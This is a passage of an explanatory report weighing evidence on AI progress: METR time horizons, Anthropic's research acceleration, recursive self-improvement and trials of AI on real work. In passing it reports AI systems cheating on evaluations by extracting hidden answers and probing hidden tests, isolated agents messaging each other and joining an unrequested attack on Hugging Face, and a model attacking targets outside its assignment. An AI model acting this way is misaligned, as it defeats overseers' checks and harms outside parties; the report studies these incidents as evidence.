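Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Cheating would also worry employers, because an agent that games a test might game a sales target too.

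METR also depends on AI companies for early access to their models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR to object if a company removes something important, though neither arrangement means that the results are wrong.

### Longer tasks and questions of judgement

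METR replaced its ageing set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is slightly longer than the 89 days METR had measured since 2024, but just over half the seven months in its original paper. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old tasks, so the rapid growth doesn't seem to be limited to the old set. But longer tasks are harder to time, so a set that includes them has to rely more on estimates.

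The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the results there were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests:

- **Designing evaluations.** Models had to invent new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff didn't consider a single one useful.
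- **Scoring philosophical arguments.** Models had to rate how good arguments were, and did worse than people.

The ability to carry out experiments and the judgement to tell which ones are worth doing both matter for research. Even a scientist who can carry out any experiment needs a supervisor if they lack that judgement, and if AI needs a supervisor for every project, the number of supervisors limits how much research it can do. Developers also can't easily train judgement by reinforcement learning, because nobody can check it quickly.

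Models do seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet none of the designs was useful, so perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth anyone's time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgement, because there are only a handful of human ratings instead of hundreds of automatic scores.

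Some research is open-ended but has results that are easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes with 82 improvements. METR estimated that a person now needs about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training another 1% faster.

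METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while people would have improved it by about 4% for $10,000 if their costs had stayed the same. METR put the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI is better value than a person, between $0 and $3,300. The person who runs the contest thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in it, but found many of them unoriginal.

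This contest is decided by measured time, so the agents' poor showing can't be due to difficulty in checking results. They seem to have lacked good new ideas for a problem on which people had already tried the obvious ones. However, METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

### From a week's work to a year's

Much research takes years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a working week of about 40 hours. Going from a week to a year takes about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50).

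| Doubling time | Time from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one | Date, if agents reach 40 hours at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | August 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | April 2030 |

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This starting point is plausible but not certain. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's capability index, a relative of the Epoch Capabilities Index, into task lengths. METR warned in its study of Anthropic that this index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

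Starting both rows a year later would still leave plenty of time before 2041, the latest arrival date that allows for a five-year lag. But there are good reasons to doubt that the horizon will keep doubling, or that an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would be as capable as that figure suggests.

Growth in computing power for training will probably slow around 2030. That would affect extrapolations to 2030 or later, but mostly not one to August 2028.

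A year of work is also different in kind from a very long task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real ones. Software can score every task automatically, so few of them call for value judgements. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Someone who runs a project for a year has to deal with all four of these difficulties, and often finds halfway through that the goal was wrong. Witkin is right that success on METR's tasks isn't enough to show that AI will soon replace office workers. But he goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about the question, because an AI that could do none of the tasks would certainly not be ready to replace those workers.

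Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR publishes no figures for 95% or 99%. Extending METR's curve gives rough estimates of both. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours imply a 95% horizon of around half an hour and a 99% horizon of around four minutes. These are guesses, since faulty tasks can make even a perfect agent fail occasionally, but they show that the tasks an agent completes almost every time are much shorter than those it completes half the time.

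How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether anyone can spot its failures. Suppose a year-long project has 50 week-long steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the project. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes the project 61% of the time, while one that succeeds at 80% finishes it about once in 70,000 attempts. But if a quick check reveals every failed step, the second agent can retry those steps and complete all 50 in an average of about 63 week-long attempts. An unreliable agent could be very useful in mathematics or programming, where checks are often quick, but almost useless in a field where mistakes take years to appear.

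### Naam's comparison with real work

AI companies have started to publish how well agents do on their employees' own tasks. The writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the benchmarks in November 2026 and concluded that the popular charts are badly misleading about both AI's current abilities and its rate of improvement. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

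The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Even so, he finds that horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This implies predicted 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. By the same comparison, the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development, are more than 100 times too long.

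A 33-fold gap does not by itself rule out powerful AI in the near future. It is about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would be only 18 months behind the benchmarks. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening because real horizons grow much more slowly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November post Naam draws on, allows a partial check. In it, OpenAI estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The last two rows of the table below show the results of a rough calculation that fits METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, treating one group as 2.8-hour tasks and the other as 5.7-hour tasks.

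| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam is clearly right about the level. The implied 80% horizon for October matches his figure of 16 minutes, although he started from more detailed data and made adjustments. Agents rated at a day or more of work on METR's tests still failed about two-thirds of OpenAI's half-day tasks.

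His claim about growth is less secure. The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or doubled about every five months. That doubling time is longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than the seven months in METR's original paper. At that rate, agents would do half of OpenAI's 40-hour tasks by mid-2028 and half of its 2,000-hour tasks by the end of 2030.

By contrast, the 80% horizon seems to double only every 19 months, and at that rate agents wouldn't reach 40 hours until about the end of 2037. The 19-month estimate is extremely sensitive to small errors because it comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. Worse results on long tasks would have made progress look faster,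 which is absurd. OpenAI's figures for long tasks therefore can't show how fast the 80% horizon is growing. Naam also had data on shorter tasks, but his growth claim covers only June to October, a short period for identifying a trend.

People can also reply to Naam on several other points:

- **Whose time counts.** METR's task lengths are times for a generally skilled programmer. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experts, this could account for a tenfold gap and leave one of about three or four times.
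- **Changing tasks.** Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability. The opposite is possible as well, if people hand over only the tasks that they expect an agent to manage.
- **Partial success.** A researcher who corrects an agent once may still save most of a day, even though the agent didn't finish alone. This helps the case that AI is useful now, but does little for the idea that it can work for weeks without supervision.

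The gap between clean and messy work is therefore real, and probably amounts to at least several months of progress. Agents are also uneven. In OpenAI's data, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average horizon doesn't reflect this unevenness, and a company that wants to remove all people from the process has to wait until agents can do the kind of task they master last.

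### Unfamiliar situations, robots and many agents at once

METR's and OpenAI's tasks mostly involve software, which is common in models' training data. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether an agent can cope with something new, by putting it in small interactive environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard agent software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

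The lower score allows a fairer comparison with other models, but the higher one may be more relevant to powerful AI, which can use whatever software works best. With either score, it is much harder to argue that AI can't handle unfamiliar problems than it was at the start of the year. The environments are still small and have definite rules, so they resemble a puzzle more than a new job.

High scores don't always make a model more useful. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early December, more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. That is one user's impression, but people rely on such impressions when they decide what to hand over to an agent.

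Jones and Tonetti's critics and supporters disagree most about robots, which language models have begun to control. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can operate robots even in tasks it wasn't specifically trained for (quoted in thezvi, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). It beat other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. In a video, the model uses real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

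Laboratory work would need much the same skills, so this is a promising sign for Amodei's virtual biologist. But a simulated robot never faces a worn joint or a spilled sample, and a company's video of successful attempts doesn't show how many failed. Working on the wiring of an old building is also much harder than handling a bottle cap.

The most striking evidence that agents can work together comes from a July 2026 evaluation in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR investigated and found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents organised themselves without anyone asking them to, which supports Amodei's picture of copies that divide up work. However, an attack on a computer system is easier to coordinate than a research programme, because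 everyone involved can see whether it has worked.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar mixture of skill and poor control in a simulation. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An employee who did this would no longer be allowed to work unsupervised, however capable they were, so people may not let agents work alone for weeks until some time after the agents become able to.

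The evidence is strongest for AI's intelligence and its ability to do well-defined tasks on its own, and weakest for the ability of large numbers of copies to do useful work together.

| Property of powerful AI | What tests demonstrate | What they leave open | What these tests don't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Near-perfect scores on very hard math problems; rapid gains on unfamiliar puzzles | Judgement: METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Whether one model does better work than top experts in most fields |
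| Interfaces | Agents write software and run experiments through a computer | Why success at OpenAI ranges from 79% to 25% between kinds of task | Directing people and laboratories better than the most capable humans |
| Autonomy | Software tasks of at least 16 human hours, half the time | Reliability, and messy work: 35% success on OpenAI's tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Projects of several weeks whose goals change on the way |
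| No body, but control of machines | Good control of a simulated robot, and some tasks with real ones | How often real robots succeed outside demonstrations | Running a whole laboratory, or designing its equipment |
| Number and speed | Over 1,000 agents running at once | How much of their speed agents lose to waiting and mistakes | Millions of copies doing expert work at 10 to 100 times human speed |
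| Division of labour | Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack | Whether agents can coordinate when success is hard to check, and stay within their instructions | Long research programmes divided among many copies |

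## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Agents that still need supervision can already help the people who build AI work faster, and faster research would bring powerful AI sooner. If powerful AI is 20 years away at the old pace, it would arrive at the end of 2046, too late to transform the world within that time. At twice the pace, it would arrive at the end of 2036, leaving ten years for the world to change. Faster research might also shorten the stage at which AI is only as good as top experts, since the same research would continue towards superintelligence.

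Faster research could also make up for a shortage of chips. If computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute takes 7.2 years to grow 50,000-fold. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the same gain would take 4.2 years, only slightly longer than at today's rates. However, a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the benefit.

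### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and headcount, and records of how much employees used AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

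Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that software or a language model can grade. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two.

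That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%. METR's judgement that the pace has doubled also relies on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

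### Why the public trend looks steady

Epoch AI's index of the best public models has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a doubling. Epoch AI's and METR's results differ partly because METR counted models that the public can't use. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer models make a lasting change in pace more likely.

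Anthropic may also have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate of progress without changing the industry's. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

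Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, suggests instead that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, so that its own index gives higher scores than Epoch AI's independent tests. It also says progress could slow again if the jump came mainly from a larger model.

If Anthropic's internal models really are improving faster, and the company releases them or their successors, the best public score on Epoch AI's index should start to rise faster than 14 points a year. If it doesn't, the doubling was probably specific to Anthropic or to Anthropic's index.

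### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but roughly guesses that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast as before and AI's share of the increase is the same, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.3.

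The other 20% is hard to pin down. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more.

METR's conclusion is surprising, as METR points out, because research has diminishing returns and much of AI's progress comes from using more computing power. At the industry's growth rates, computing power supplies about 60% of the growth in effective compute and better methods about 40%. If an index of ability follows effective compute, and computing power grew no faster than before, methods must have improved more than three times as fast as before for ability to improve 1.9 times as fast. For ability to improve 1.4 times as fast, methods would need to improve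 only twice as fast. Anthropic's growth rates may differ from the industry's, but this calculation makes the lower half of METR's range easier to believe.

AI was still mostly an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The speed-up so far therefore hasn't depended on the kind of autonomy that powerful AI would need.

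METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power for training and experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

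METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people voted with emoji and put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that METR had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions in its own research.

The claim is hard to believe if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier fourfold claim. For that claim to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it, including the hours spent in meetings and thinking. It calls even that very unlikely. Someone who gets a piece of code in ten minutes instead of two hours might honestly answer "12 times" and mean only that task.

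Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company's research would speed up by less than that, because some of the time goes on waiting for computers to run experiments. Suppose people's work and waiting each take half the time between an idea and its result. If people become 12 times as fast, research takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it speeds up about 1.8 times. Even if people's work took no time, research would only be twice as fast. The true split is unknown, but a modest amount of waiting is enough to reconcile the polls with METR's estimate.

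### What the companies report

Anthropic has published several figures of its own, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Employees' guesses about their own work, with the best internal model and without AI |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day in spring 2026 and in earlier years |
| Less than 2 times | Speed of research with AI and without it, in the August 2026 risk report |
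| At least 1.5 times | Speed-up given in the system card (the technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| About 1.7 times | Acceleration given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's index has risen since October 2025 and before it |

The last two figures are closer than they look. METR's is higher only because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae. Anthropic had also become less confident in the August report's estimate because the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

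Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, but the gain may still be large. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. In a simple case where coding counts for a third of the result, multiplying the code by eight and leaving everything else unchanged doubles output, because 2 is the cube root of 8. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about quality is strong, since AI can easily produce long-winded code. Even if each researcher's output doubled, the company would speed up by less than that if its computing power didn't keep up.

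Models have made larger gains on a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent improved the record by only about 1.5%. This contrast suggests that AI is much better at applying known improvements than at finding new ones.

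Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads comes closest to measuring autonomy. In September the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share of the value may also be smaller than its share of the work, because METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone.

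Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that almost full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Two data points, 1% in February and 26% in August, are too few to support a precise date. A straight line through them reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in about February 2027. Neither allows for the possibility that the last 10% of tasks are the hardest.

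OpenAI has set itself a series of named goals instead. In September it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting priorities. This definition allows for a lot of human help. Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and in October the agents were completing only about a third of tasks of that length unaided.

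OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This would be a much larger step up from an intern than the name suggests, because a researcher has to choose the question and notice when the answer is wrong without relying on somebody else.

### Two papers that their human authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested those missing abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The papers' authors were well placed to judge the results because they had worked on the same questions.

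The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure was not unique to Anthropic's model.

This is a small study, and Anthropic's unreleased models are probably better than Opus 4.8. Its standard was also high, because an assistant could do all the engineering and save a researcher months without ever writing an acceptable paper. But the result is consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic and with agents' poor results on other work that requires judgement, including the short time horizons that Naam finds on companies' real tasks. For now, the supply of human supervisors still limits how much AI can speed up research.

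### When the loop would sustain itself

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, would remove that limit. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated AI research would compress many years of progress into months. Whether this happens depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models when acceleration would sustain itself.

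Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress speeds itself up only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose each step doubles the efficiency of AI, and the first step takes 12 months. If AI does all the research, the same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers, and research might go twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it needs 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If this pattern continues, each step takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in the equations an unlimited number of steps fit into four years.

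| Research speeds up at each step by | Work needed grows at each step by | Length of the first four steps, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 12, 9, 7, 5 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 41 |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 12, 14, 16, 18 |

Discoveries get harder at the same rate in the first and last rows. But in the last row, doubling the efficiency of AI speeds up research by a factor of only 1.3, because people still make the decisions or because experiments have to wait for chips, and this is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. Automating the last few tasks could therefore matter far more than automating the first half, as it does in models of the whole economy.

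We can't tell from METR's doubling which row is right, because AI could make research twice as fast once, after which progress would continue at a steady, higher rate. Evidence for self-sustaining feedback would be a series of steps, each taking less time than the last, that growth in staff, money and chips could not explain. Staff, money and chips are all growing quickly now, so progress can speed up even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If their growth slows around 2030, weak feedback would slow too, but strong feedback could continue on better methods alone, at least for a while.

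thezvi concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in the way. METR is more careful. It sees a significant risk of still faster progress, but says it may be missing important bottlenecks. Its caution seems right, because human judgement could be the bottleneck even if there are plenty of chips and data.

Powerful AI could still arrive in time to transform the world by 2046 even if this threshold is never crossed. A lasting doubling of the pace would bring its arrival forward by years. Crossing the threshold matters more for how quickly superintelligence would follow.

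### Who can check the figures

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report, which ran to about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, or details of the bottlenecks and forecasts it examined. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

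Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster too. This is a serious reason, since the details would help anyone trying to build AI. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

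METR's judgement is easier to trust because it took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and because its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. However, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

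Anthropic has incentives to report either a high speedup or a low one. When the assessment appeared, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could attract investors. But a high figure could show that it had crossed one of its own safety thresholds. In August, the public version of its risk report said that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times, and said the true figure was more likely to be lower but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

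METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

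Even if AI companies were more open, the uncertainty about messy work would remain. Skill at the easily graded tasks in Anthropic's index may help AI research more than it helps medicine or management. But METR says that the index has sometimes grown less than real-world effects have. Although internal data can show that a company's models are improving faster, the value of that improvement to a hospital or an engineering firm has to be measured at the hospital or firm.

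McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. The most useful addition would be a breakdown by stage of research, with the share of important decisions that people still make. A fall in that share while progress kept accelerating would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another rise in the amount of code.

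## Trials and single cases of AI on real work

Anthropic's employees guessed that AI made them 12 times as productive, but nobody compared them with similar employees who worked without it. In a randomised trial, researchers make that comparison by using something like a coin toss to decide who uses AI, or on which tasks, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Unlike a benchmark, which measures what a model can do on a prepared task, a trial measures how much more people achieve with AI than without it, after subtracting the time they lose to its mistakes.

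### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers, paid $150 an hour. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each job, whether AI was allowed. The programmers finished 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

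In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and much of what they knew was not written down where the AI could read it. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

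METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

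Both later intervals include zero effect, and METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

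A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if programmers withhold tasks from it. Suppose their tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for four in ten and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of their time. The measured saving falls to 12.5% if they withhold half of the tasks that benefit, and to zero if they withhold all of them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), fits this explanation. AI saved about 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten a lot. METR thinks that its own figures are probably a lower bound and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

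In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly programmers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. We can't tell from the survey whether the others were exaggerating.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

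Amodei's virtual biologist would direct people at the laboratory bench. The nearest thing to a test of this comes from research on the danger that AI might help amateurs make viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to learn a set of techniques over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

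Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but even this gap could be due to chance. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

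So the trial ruled out a huge effect but not a useful one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models caused some of the failures, often by suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and materials. But 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. A novice who doesn't know what to ask, or when an answer is wrong, gets little from an expert adviser. The trial is therefore much better evidence about how useful chatbots are for looking things up than about how well AI could run a laboratory.

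### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compares AI working alone with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 written conversations. The humans included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was more persuasive, even when the experts picked their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

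The AI seems to have won by supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This supports the idea that AI can outperform experts without superhuman insight, by producing work of roughly expert quality at machine speed. But the experiments used only text, so a canvasser couldn't use tone of voice or facial expressions, and winning a conversation is a far narrower job than running a campaign.

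### How quickly the results age

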